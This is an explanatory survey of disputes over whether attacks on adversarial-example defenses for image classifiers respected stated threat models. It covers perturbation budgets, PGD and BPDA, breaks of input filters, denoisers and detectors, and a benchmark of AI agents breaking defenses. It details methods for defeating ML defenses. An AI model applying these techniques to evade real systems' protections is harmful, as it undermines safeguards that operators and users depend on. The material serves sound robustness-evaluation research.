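# Disputes over whether attacks on adversarial-example defenses respected the stated threat model

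## What is a threat model, and when does an attack refute a defense?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which give pictures labels such as "truck" or "airplane". The alteration is usually so small that a person still sees a truck, but the classifier labels it an airplane. In 2013, two groups, one including Christian Szegedy and the other Battista Biggio, independently showed how to compute such images for neural networks. Researchers have since proposed many defenses, and others have broken a large share of them.

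A threat model states what an attacker knows, wants and may do, and defenders claim that their defense holds under those conditions. When an attack breaks a defense, the two sides often argue over whether it respected the threat model. The defenders may object that the attacker changed the image more than they had allowed, knew something they had assumed to be secret, or used more computation than any real attacker would. The attacker may reply that the defenders never stated those limits, or stated them only after the attack.

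Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide whose nine authors include people who build defenses and people who break them. They ask researchers who propose a defense to state the attacker's goals (any wrong label, or one particular wrong label), capabilities (above all, how much the attacker may change the picture) and knowledge. Without such a statement, they argue, a claim is often either trivially easy to refute, because anyone can "break" the defense by pasting a photograph of an airplane over a picture of a truck, or impossible to refute, because the defenders can rule out any attack by adding limits later.

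### How far the image may change

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Write $x$ for the original, $x'$ for the altered image and $\delta = x' - x$ for the difference. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three distances in wide use:

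- L0 is the number of pixels that differ at all, however much each one changes.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, with no limit on how many values change.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest distance that the threat model allows, so it is meaningful only if the paper also says how distance is measured. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, or about 0.031, gives an L∞ distance of 0.031, an L2 distance of 1.74, and an L0 distance of 1,024, since every pixel has changed. Turning only one pixel from black to white gives almost the same L2 distance, 1.73, but an L∞ distance of 1, the largest possible.

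L∞ is the usual distance metric in the disputes over CIFAR-10. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a reason for it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An ordinary digital image stores each value in steps of 1/255, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than one step. That argument alone does not justify the customary budget of 8/255, which is eight steps. This budget rests on the looser idea that the picture still looks the same. As Carlini and Wagner acknowledged, "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity."

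The unit used for the budget can also cause confusion. Some papers give nominally the same budget as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and others as 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 7.9/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses, marks the entries that use the smaller figure.

### How attackers search

Attackers usually work from the loss, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each of the 3,072 values, whether raising or lowering it would make the classifier more wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of the full budget in that direction:

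$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $y$ is the correct label. They argue that it works because the changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, a shift of $\varepsilon$ in every input moves the output by about $\varepsilon m n$, which is large when $n$ is large, even if $\varepsilon$ is too small to see.

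Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and corrects its course each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

$S$ is the set of permitted changes, α is the step size, and the projection Π returns the image to the budget if a step takes it outside. For L∞, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original. The attacker normally starts from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the search from other points. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close together. They therefore conjectured that no attacker using only gradients would do much better.

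### Robust accuracy

The quantity in dispute is nearly always robust accuracy: the share of images for which the classifier labels every permitted version correctly. For a classifier $f$ and a distance $D$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } D(x, x') \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

The unaltered image is one of the permitted versions, so the network's mistakes on unaltered images count too. The formula refers only to which images exist, not to any attack. Researchers who build defenses agree with those who attack them on this point. Mądry and colleagues, for example, describe their goal as a guarantee that no allowed attack will fool the network.

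Nobody can compute this number by checking. Within 8/255, each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 levels, which gives as many as 10<sup>3,780</sup> permitted versions of one photograph. So researchers run an attack and report the share of images that survive it, and papers call that figure robust accuracy as well. As Carlini and Wagner point out, an attack yields only an upper bound on robustness, while a lower bound takes a proof. The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues show how the bound moves:

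| Attack on the same CIFAR-10 network, budget 8/255 | Images still correct |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, using the network's own weights | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, own weights | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, own weights | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy trained without the defense | 86.0% |

RobustBench lists a model from that paper at 44.04% under its own set of attacks. The drop from 45.8% doesn't discredit the paper, which reported that figure as a result against particular attacks and invited others to improve on them.

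A defense that makes random choices at test time may label the same picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, notes that the definition of robust accuracy differs for such defenses. A paper proposing one has to specify whether robust accuracy means an average over runs or something stricter.

### What the attacker knows

The last two rows of the table describe an attacker who had no access to the defended network's weights. Threat models differ most on this point, and the usual names for them are given below.

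A white-box attacker knows the whole defended model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines this to include the training data, the architecture, the training settings and any countermeasures added to the model. If the defense makes random choices, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that the attacker knows how the defense makes them but not what the result of a particular choice will be.

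A black-box attacker lacks the model's weights but may be able to send it images and read its answers. A careful threat model specifies whether such queries are possible, whether the answers include confidence scores or only labels, and how many queries the attacker gets. The attacker can instead use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, making adversarial images with full knowledge of the substitute's weights, and sending those images to the target. This works because different models often make the same mistake on the same altered image, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed when they tested images made for one of their networks on another.

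Gray-box covers everything between white-box and black-box, which makes it the least informative of the labels. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights and one who knows the weights but not the training data, and these two have very different chances of success.

An oblivious attacker does not know that a defense exists and attacks the undefended model. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call this the zero-knowledge adversary and rank it as the weakest of three. The strongest is the perfect-knowledge adversary. Between them is an attacker who knows the defense scheme and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

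### Limits on the image and limits on the attacker

A threat model therefore contains limits of two different sorts, and many of the later disputes come from treating them alike.

The budget limits how much the altered image may differ from the original. Anyone who has both images and the defended model can check an attack in a few seconds by subtracting one image from the other, finding the largest difference, and running the classifier. The result doesn't depend on who produced the altered image or how.

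Limits on knowledge, queries and computation restrict how the attacker finds an adversarial image. An image computed from stolen weights may be identical to one that a black-box attacker found after 50,000 queries, so one has to examine the attacker's method, not the image, to judge whether the attacker kept to these limits.

If a robustness claim covers a white-box attacker with no stated limit on computation, any misclassified image within the perturbation budget counts against it, whether the image comes from PGD, a transfer attack, random guessing or manual editing. An attacker with full knowledge of the defense and unlimited computation could have found the same image. One such image does not refute a claimed percentage, though. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a claim of 80% robust accuracy on them allows 2,000 failures, and an attack must produce more than that to refute it. Researchers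 who test on a random sample of 1,000 should also allow for a sampling error of a point or so in either direction.

A white-box attack does not by itself refute a claim about a less informed attacker. Suppose Mądry and colleagues had claimed only that their network keeps 60% accuracy against an attacker who has to work from an independently trained copy. The white-box result of 45.8% would not contradict them, because it proves that the adversarial images exist but not that this attacker would find enough of them. The attack they ran from such a copy left accuracy at 64.2%. To refute the weaker claim, a critic would need a better attack that also works only from an independently trained copy.

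Their paper makes both kinds of claim. The guarantee covers every change in the set $S$, so it limits only the image. The conjecture is about attackers who rely on gradients, and Mądry and colleagues compare this limit on the attacker to cryptography, where security proofs commonly assume an adversary with bounded computing time. If someone found a misclassified image within $S$ without using gradients, it would count against the guarantee but would not contradict the conjecture.

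The settings are also nested. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, since it can ignore the weights and query a private copy of the model or train a substitute. So a defense that really holds against white-box attackers also holds against black-box attackers with the same budget, but the reverse does not follow. Carlini and Wagner used this ordering to save work. A detector that fails against an oblivious attacker will also fail against informed ones, and if the white-box attack fails, there is no point in trying the black-box version.

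In practice, a black-box attack sometimes does more damage than a white-box one. Since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, this means that the white-box attack was a poor one. Often the cause is gradient masking, in which the defense makes the gradients useless without removing the adversarial images. For example, one defense on the RobustBench leaderboard, built on neural differential equations, scored 71.28% under the standard attacks but 64.20% once the testers added images transferred from its underlying model. A white-box attacker could have used those images too, so 64.20% is the better estimate of white-box robustness.

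NIST calls the white-box assumption very strong and regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind. It studies white-box attackers because they show the worst case. Authors who care about a particular product may reasonably assume a weaker attacker.

The burden of proof is uneven in all of these settings. Athalye and colleagues write that one way around a defense is enough to show that it fails, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Attackers can also combine their results. If one attack succeeds on 15% of the images and another succeeds on a different 15%, each leaves accuracy at 85%, which does not refute a claim of 80%, but together they reduce it to 70%, which does. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask authors to score each image against the attack that is most effective on it, instead of reporting the average for each attack separately. In the slides for their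 talk, Athalye and colleagues describe the proper aim of an evaluation as failing to show that the defense is wrong.

The asymmetry is logical, and refuting a defense does not necessarily take less work than proposing one. For their 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues estimate that about ten papers propose new defenses for every one that re-examines old ones, so a defense may be unbroken only because nobody has tried to break it.

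### Four breaks of one claim

Suppose a paper claims that its defense achieves 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255 against a white-box attacker, with no other limits on the attacker. This figure is hypothetical but close to reported results. The best figure on RobustBench after all known attacks is 73.71%, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomized defense, a type that RobustBench does not rank. Suppose four critics then publish attacks, and each reports that accuracy falls to 30%.

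**An attack with a budget of 16/255** does not refute the claim, which covers only changes of up to 8/255. Nor does a collapse at 16/255 imply weakness at 8/255. On handwritten digits, the network of Mądry and colleagues resisted attacks up to the budget it was trained for, then lost accuracy sharply just beyond it. The critic can still count any altered pictures whose largest change happens to stay within 8/255. Large budgets can also help check the defense's original evaluation. At 0.5 an attacker can turn every picture plain gray, so no classifier can do better than guess. If the attack used in that evaluation still leaves accuracy high at 0.5, the attack is broken and the claimed 80% is suspect, but not refuted.

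**An attack with a budget of 8/255 that runs 1,000 steps of PGD, where the authors ran 10, refutes the claim.** Ten steps was a setting in the authors' experiment, not a limit on the attacker. Their 80% was therefore only an upper bound, which the longer search has lowered. Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000, and they advise authors to double the number of steps and check whether the attack improves. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. If the authors had claimed robustness only "against attackers who take at most ten gradient steps", this attack would not have refuted the claim, but few readers would have cared about it.

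Some defenses include an operation that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. Attackers then replace it with a smooth approximation when they compute the direction of each step, a technique called BPDA. An attack that does this within a budget of 8/255 also refutes the claim, because the gradient only guides the search and an inaccurate one can only hurt the attacker. However, the critic must score the finished images on the real defense, with the rounding in place, and not on the approximation. RobustBench accepts such results, and lists one defense at 75.28% accuracy under the standard attacks and 73.10% after an attack of this kind.

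When a defense claims robustness within 8/255 in L∞ and a critic breaks it with a budget of 8/255 in a different distance, whether the attack refutes the claim depends on which distance the critic used. Measuring the attack images again in L∞ settles the question. If the critic used plain L2, which is a much stricter limit, the attack refutes the claim. The largest single change can never exceed the Euclidean length of the whole change, so every image within 8/255 in L2 is also within 8/255 in L∞. Some papers, however, use a normalized L2 that averages the squared changes over all the values before taking the root. A limit of 8/255 in that unit equals 1.74 in plain L2, enough to turn one pixel from black to white. Images changed that way are far outside the L∞ budget and don't refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to a critic who answers an L2 claim with L∞ images,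 where the finding may be useful but is not a break. The claim itself would be at fault only if the defense paper had said "perturbations of size 8/255" without naming a distance. The attack would then refute the claim on one reading but not on another, which would show that the claim was ambiguous.

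## Must a defense withstand an attacker who knows it is in place?

Many of the defenses that researchers proposed in 2017 and 2018 are filters that sit in front of an ordinary classifier. Write $f$ for the classifier and $g$ for the filter, so that the defended system labels an image $x'$ as $f(g(x'))$. An oblivious attacker looks for an image that fools $f$ alone. An attacker who knows about the filter looks for an image that fools the two together:

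$$\text{oblivious: } \max_{x'} L\big(f(x'), y\big) \qquad\qquad \text{aware: } \max_{x'} L\big(f(g(x')), y\big)$$

An oblivious attacker and one who knows about the filter have the same perturbation budget, and both attackers' images must pass through the filter. The oblivious attacker's images often fail because the filter disturbs a pattern that was tuned to the classifier $f$, but another image within the budget might still succeed. The dispute is over whether authors may claim robustness when they have tested only the oblivious attack.

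### Where the oblivious attacker came from

Researchers usually credit the zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware of the defense, to Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*. Carlini and Wagner write that they took all three of their attackers from that paper, and Carlini and colleagues cite it for the term "zero-knowledge". But Biggio and colleagues describe only two attackers, and neither is unaware of a defense. One has perfect knowledge of the classifier, and the other knows the type of classifier and the features it uses but has to train a substitute on other data.

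Their paper supports the opposite view. They urge designers to anticipate what an attacker will do and show how little an attacker needs to know. In their main experiment, on software that detects malicious PDF files, the less informed attacker trained a substitute model on only 100 files and evaded detection almost as often as the attacker with perfect knowledge.

The oblivious attacker in later papers, one who does not know the defense is in place, comes from Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of ten detectors. Carlini and Wagner wrote that any defense should trivially withstand such an attacker, and they included the test because some of the ten detectors did not. Other researchers then cited the study as if it let them choose among three threat models.

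In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues write that there is "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense, and that resisting one is a bare minimum that in no way suggests the defense will resist anything else. They add that Carlini and Wagner regret not making this explicit in their 2017 study, and they discourage researchers from citing that study in support of the oblivious threat model. (Wagner is not one of the nine people who wrote the guide.) By 2019, at least two conference papers had caused arguments over whether a defense must withstand an attacker who knows it is in place.

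### Input transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested five filters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three of them were simple: averaging the classifier's answers over 30 random crops, storing colors with fewer bits, and JPEG compression. The other two were more elaborate:

- Total variation minimization drops a random half of the pixels and then reconstructs the smoothest image that agrees with the rest.
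- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5 × 5 patches of clean photographs. For each patch of the input, the filter finds similar ones in a database of a million and picks one, in some experiments at random from the ten nearest.

Guo and colleagues measured the size of an attack by dividing the length of the change by the length of the original image:

$$\frac{\|x - x'\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

Guo and colleagues report that their best defenses eliminate 60% of gray-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks, at a change of about 8% by this measure. They define a gray-box attacker as one who has the classifier's architecture and weights but "is unaware of the defense strategy that is being used". The black-box attacker was also unaware of the defense. For the black-box test, they retrained the classifier on filtered images and reused the adversarial images they had already computed for the ordinary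 classifier.

In a further experiment they attacked the retrained classifiers directly. The results, at a change of 6%, were as follows:

| Attack | Random crops | Total variation | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| FGSM (one step) | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% |

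In the total variation column, the crudest attack, which takes a single step, was the most effective, and the attack with the strongest optimizer was the least. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a sign that the iterative attacks are getting stuck, since many small steps should do at least as well as one large one.

Athalye and colleagues then attacked the filters with full knowledge of them. They averaged the gradient over the random choices and approximated it where a filter had none. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defense, and on a sample of 1,000 images they could make the classifier give whatever wrong label they had picked at random. The size of the change was not in dispute. They used 1%, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered. (Their text gives the root-mean-square change as 0.05 and their summary table gives 0.005. Only the smaller figure fits a 1% change,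 because the root-mean-square value of a typical photograph is around a half.)

Athalye and colleagues say they broke the defenses they studied "in the original threat model each paper considers". For this defense, that is true under some versions of the paper but not others.

The first version described the direct attack on the retrained classifiers as a "white-box setting in which the adversary knows the input transformations" and reported that, with the better filters, the classifiers still labeled up to 50% of the adversarial images correctly. An attacker who knows the filters and reduces accuracy to 0% has plainly refuted that result. Athalye and colleagues seem to have had this wording in mind, since they discuss the paper's results as white-box attacks.

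The January 2018 version calls the setting gray-box and defines a gray-box attacker as one who does not know about the filters, though one sentence still describes three of the filters as "fairly robust defenses in the white-box setting". Under the new definition, the break was outside the threat model, because an attacker must know that a filter exists to average over its random choices. The claim that the filters eliminate 60% of gray-box attacks still stands. The new label was also more accurate, because even in the first version Guo and colleagues describe running four standard attacks against the retrained networks, but describe no step in which the attacks took account of quilting or total variation.

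The relabeling was not a response to the published attack, which appeared in February 2018. Private contact may have contributed, since Athalye and colleagues thank Laurens van der Maaten, one of the defense's authors, for discussing the defense with them.

But Guo and colleagues aimed for more than the gray-box result. In the January version, they still list, as one of three aims, defenses that remain effective when the attacker "has information on the defense strategy being used". They criticize rival defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They also argue, wrongly as the attack showed, that a filter which is random and has no gradient is hard to attack even for someone who knows both $f$ and $g$.

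The attack therefore shows that the defense in the January version missed its aim and that the reasoning behind its design was wrong, but it does not refute the reported percentage. Athalye and colleagues advise critics who use a different threat model to say so, so that readers can see that the original claim still stands. By their own standard, they should have added a sentence about the gray-box definition.

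They did add a footnote, based on a conversation with Guo and colleagues, saying that the defense may be stronger if the attacker lacks "complete information about the exact quilting process used". Those details are a much narrower secret than the existence of the filter. Carlini and colleagues accept such secrets if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them by sending queries. The patch database might be easy to replace, since ImageNet contains plenty of other patches, but the classifier was trained on quilted images and might need retraining. The footnote reports no experiment on whether an attacker could extract the details through queries. The general procedure could not be the secret, because Guo and colleagues had published their code.

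### Pixel Deflection and the guided denoiser

Two more filters appeared at CVPR 2018, a computer vision conference. Pixel Deflection, by Aaditya Prakash and colleagues, replaces some randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) proposes the other, a neural network that estimates the adversarial noise in an image and subtracts it.

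The main idea of the denoiser concerns how to train it. An ordinary denoiser learns to make the cleaned image $\hat{x}$ match the original $x$ pixel by pixel. Liao and colleagues found that this hardly helped. At a budget of 4/255, their pixel-trained network removed about a fifth of the noise, but accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%. The little noise that remained grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until it changed the label. They therefore trained the denoiser to make the classifier's internal response match instead:

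$$\mathcal{L} = \big\| f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \big\|_1$$

where $f_l$ is the output of one of the classifier's last layers. A denoiser of this type won first place in a competition on defenses at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

Liao and colleagues state in their abstract that the denoiser makes the classifier more robust to "either white-box or black-box adversarial attacks". They call an attack white-box when the attacker computes it on the classifier being defended, alone or together with other models, but that classifier does not include the denoiser. In a footnote to the description of their test images, but not in the abstract, they acknowledge that their white-box attacks "should be called oblivious attacks according to Carlini and Wagner's definition".

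The test was easy for the defense to pass, even for a test against an oblivious attacker. Liao and colleagues trained the denoiser on 210,000 adversarial images, made by running seven attacks on 30,000 photographs. Both attacks in the white-box test were among those seven. Carlini and colleagues later warned against testing a defense on the attacks used to train it, because the defense can overfit to them.

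In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked both filters with a budget of 4/255. The denoiser is a neural network with ordinary gradients, so they ran standard PGD on the denoiser and classifier combined. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack produced the wrong label of their choice every time. Pixel Deflection has a step without a gradient, for which they used BPDA. Accuracy again fell to 0%, and they obtained the label of their choice on 97% of images, counting an image only if the attack worked in nine runs out of ten.

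They describe 4/255 as stricter than the budgets in the original papers, but for the denoiser it is the smaller of the two budgets that Liao and colleagues tested (4 and 16 on the 0–255 scale). Either way, the attack stayed within the limit on changes to the image.

Athalye and Carlini quote the footnote, ask which threat model is the right one, and answer that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful". They do not argue that Liao and colleagues had claimed to resist an aware attacker. They concede that the denoiser may work as the footnote describes, but object that this is of little use, which is a more candid position than the earlier phrase about the original threat model. The attack does refute the abstract if "white-box" has its usual meaning.

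### Is a claim about oblivious attackers worth making?

Neither Guo and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues give a full argument for assuming an oblivious attacker, but one can build a reasonable case from what they say. The argument would be that real attackers mostly use ready-made tools and don't study their targets, and that getting around a particular filter takes skill and time, while filters require few resources. A result against existing attacks is also a sensible first step for research. Each of these premises has some merit.

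Liao and colleagues write that white-box attacks are "less likely to happen in practical systems", and Guo and colleagues also observe that attackers rarely have direct access to a model. These remarks concern access to the weights and don't show that an attacker would be unaware of the defense. Someone without the weights may still know that a company uses a denoiser. Athalye and Carlini also say that even a black-box attacker may know which defense is in place and lack only its exact parameters.

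The premise that attackers don't know about the defense is more convincing when a company builds a product on a classifier whose weights anyone can download, such as the Inception v3 model Liao and colleagues used, and adds a private filter. People will compute adversarial images for the public classifier, share them, and try them on many products. Most of these people will never have heard of the filter, and it may well stop their images.

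Attackers tend not to stay unaware of a defense. An attacker whose image fails has learned that something is different about the product. Athalye and Carlini expect any serious attacker to consider the possibility of a defense and try to get around it. Spam suggests that mass attackers do this too. Biggio and colleagues mention that spammers disguise common spam words to evade filters, and a workaround is worth finding because it serves for millions of messages. The assumption that attackers are unaware of a defense is most plausible for a filter that protects something of little value or that few people use. Carlini and colleagues note that some of the attacks researchers like to discuss, such as fooling self-driving cars, may offer little financial reward.

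A company could also try to keep the existence of its filter secret, but this secret fails the first of the two conditions that Carlini and colleagues set. If attackers learned that the company uses a denoiser, it would have to develop a different defense, whereas it could replace a leaked password in a minute. A published defense is in a worse position still, since attackers can read in the paper how the filter works.

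The work needed to adapt an attack depends on the defense. The denoiser required almost none, because standard PGD worked without modification. The input transformations required more. Guo and colleagues had predicted that the way quilting joins its patches would complicate approximating the gradient, and Athalye and colleagues had to develop BPDA before they could attack such filters. Only the first attacker had to do this work, however. Athalye and colleagues released their code, and within months Athalye and Carlini described their attack on Pixel Deflection as a direct application of existing techniques.

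Much of the remaining effort in adapting an attack goes into getting an unfamiliar defense to run and working out which known technique applies. AI agents may be able to take over this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent, given a defense's code, can produce adversarial images that break it. One agent broke 75% of the defenses written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research projects. An agent using a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. The gap between exercises and real defenses suggests that untidy research code was still a considerable obstacle for the models of early 2025. These figures are probably a lower limit on what agents can do at the end of 2026. Even a success rate of one in five matters, because an attacker without expertise can cheaply run an agent on many defenses. Defenses protected only by the effort of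 adapting an attack will become easier to break as agents reduce that effort.

A weak filter may not be worth having even if it takes little compute, because some filters reduce accuracy on ordinary images. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the classifier without a filter was right on 76% of clean photographs, and the retrained classifiers with filters were right on 65% to 70%. Every user loses that accuracy whether or not anyone attacks. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are rare and the errors they cause do little harm, any loss of accuracy may be unacceptable. The premise that real attackers are few and careless therefore makes it harder to justify losing 6 to 11 points of accuracy to stop them.

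The denoisers do better on this count. Even the pixel-trained one lowered accuracy on clean images by only 1.4 points. The argument has some force for a filter that reduces accuracy so little, and a company might reasonably install one alongside other protections. But it is a weak argument for publishing a new filter because, as Athalye and Carlini note, many earlier schemes already stop oblivious attackers. A new one would have to be more accurate or require less computation than those, and the paper proposing it would need to include the comparison.

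**Testing a defense against existing attacks is a first step.** Carlini and Wagner began with an oblivious attacker, one who doesn't know the defense is in place, but passing that test predicts very little about how a defense will do against an attacker who does know. One of the ten detectors they tested caught 98.5% of the oblivious attacks on handwritten digits, yet an attacker who targeted it succeeded every time. The denoiser and the input transformations also did well against existing attacks and then failed against attacks designed for them.

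An attack can fail even when a model is not robust. In a 2013 study by Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than the other classifiers, because the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. The networks became much easier to evade when the researchers added a term that pulled the search toward legitimate files, which showed that the first result had overstated the networks' robustness.

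Carlini and colleagues go further and argue that the motive for the research makes no difference. They list three reasons for studying robustness: to stop a real attacker, to find out how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machine vision is from human vision. The second and third require the strongest attack anyone can find, since an attacker's ignorance is irrelevant to the worst case. It is less clear that the first does. According to the guide, a paper about protecting a particular spam filter from outsiders needs a different evaluation from one about the worst-case behavior of a self-driving car. If a defender could show that a product's attackers never adapt, an oblivious test would measure the right thing. "No justification" is therefore slightly too strong, though the defender would need evidence about those attackers, and the case for the filter would hold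 only until they began to adapt.

Researchers can also learn things from oblivious experiments that aren't about security. Liao and colleagues found that a small amount of leftover noise grows as it passes through the classifier. This is a result about neural networks, and the later break of their defense doesn't affect it. They could have reported it, along with the exact attacks that their denoiser removes, without calling any of those attacks white-box.

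## Do detectors of adversarial images survive an attacker who is aware of them?

The filters in the previous section were meant to restore an altered image's correct label. A detector only has to flag the image and reject it, which looks easier. An attacker who knows about the detector needs an image within the perturbation budget that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, adapts the definition of robust accuracy to this setting. With ⊥ for a rejection,

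$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x) = y \ \text{ and } \ f(x') \in \{y, \bot\} \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } D(x, x') \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. A stricter detection threshold stops more adversarial images but also rejects more ordinary ones, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary images the detector rejects. Carlini and Wagner ask authors to report at least the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

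The word "white-box" is also ambiguous. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues list the attacker's knowledge of the classifier separately from knowledge of the detector. So, as with the guided denoiser, "white-box" may describe an oblivious attacker, who knows the classifier but not the detector.

### Ten detectors and one joint function

In a 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one fully informed about it, and one who knows about it but doesn't have the trained model. Three of the detectors used a second neural network to recognize adversarial images, and the others relied on statistical tests, blurring or randomness.

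They started from their own attack on ordinary classifiers. Write $Z(x)_i$ for the classifier's raw score for class $i$ (its "logit", before conversion to a probability) and $t$ for the wrong label the attacker wants. The attack looks for the image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the score for $t$ rises relative to the others, and stops falling once that score leads by a margin κ. A large κ produces "high-confidence" adversarial images, which matter in two of the disputes below. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

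One detector, by Grosse and colleagues, needed no new attack. They had retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images, so Carlini and Wagner simply attacked the retrained network and asked for one of the ordinary labels. Gong and colleagues had instead trained a separate detector network, whose output $Z_D(x)$ is positive for images it takes to be adversarial. For that, Carlini and Wagner joined the two networks into one function with $N+1$ classes:

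$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N \\ \big(Z_D(x) + 1\big) \cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{if } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

Here $Z_F$ stands for the classifier's scores, and we assume the largest is positive. When $Z_D$ is positive, the last entry is larger than every ordinary score, so $G$ outputs "adversarial". When $Z_D$ is negative, the last entry is below the largest ordinary score, and $G$ outputs the classifier's own label. An image that $G$ labels $t$ has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector, so the old attack can run on $G$ unchanged.

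Multiplying by the largest score keeps the extra entry on the same scale as the others. The attack has only one constant, $c$, to balance distance against success. If the loss changed by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single value of $c$ would work, because the label would have almost no effect at some points and the distance would have almost none at others.

These are some of the results:

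| Detector | Images | Oblivious attack | Mean L2 distance, no detector | Mean L2 distance, aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | Digits | 98.5% detected | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong) | Digits | 98% detected | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network attached to the classifier's inner layers (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, at 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | Digits | Detected, no rate given | 2.05 | 3.81 |
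| Dropout (Feinman) | Digits | 75% detected | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout (Feinman) | CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

An attacker who knew about the first two detectors succeeded on every image and had to change each image by only 10% more to evade Grosse and colleagues' detector.

The dropout detector runs the classifier many times with random neurons switched off and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first put its uncertainty score into $G$, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. The score was computed from probabilities instead of logits, so its scale was wrong for the search. They then dropped $G$ and searched for images that several copies of the network, each with random neurons switched off, would all label $t$. This succeeded 98% of the time, so judging the detector by the first attack alone would have greatly overrated it.

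In Carlini and Wagner's overall tally, five detectors added no robustness against the aware attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Against an oblivious attacker with a strong attack, six were already much less effective than researchers had believed. The "only on simple data" category is hard to reconcile with the results for the dropout detector, which increased the required distance fivefold on CIFAR-10 but less than twofold on digits. Carlini and Wagner call it the only one of the ten that they did not completely break. Combining detectors did not help much either. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, evaded a combination of several with small changes to the image.

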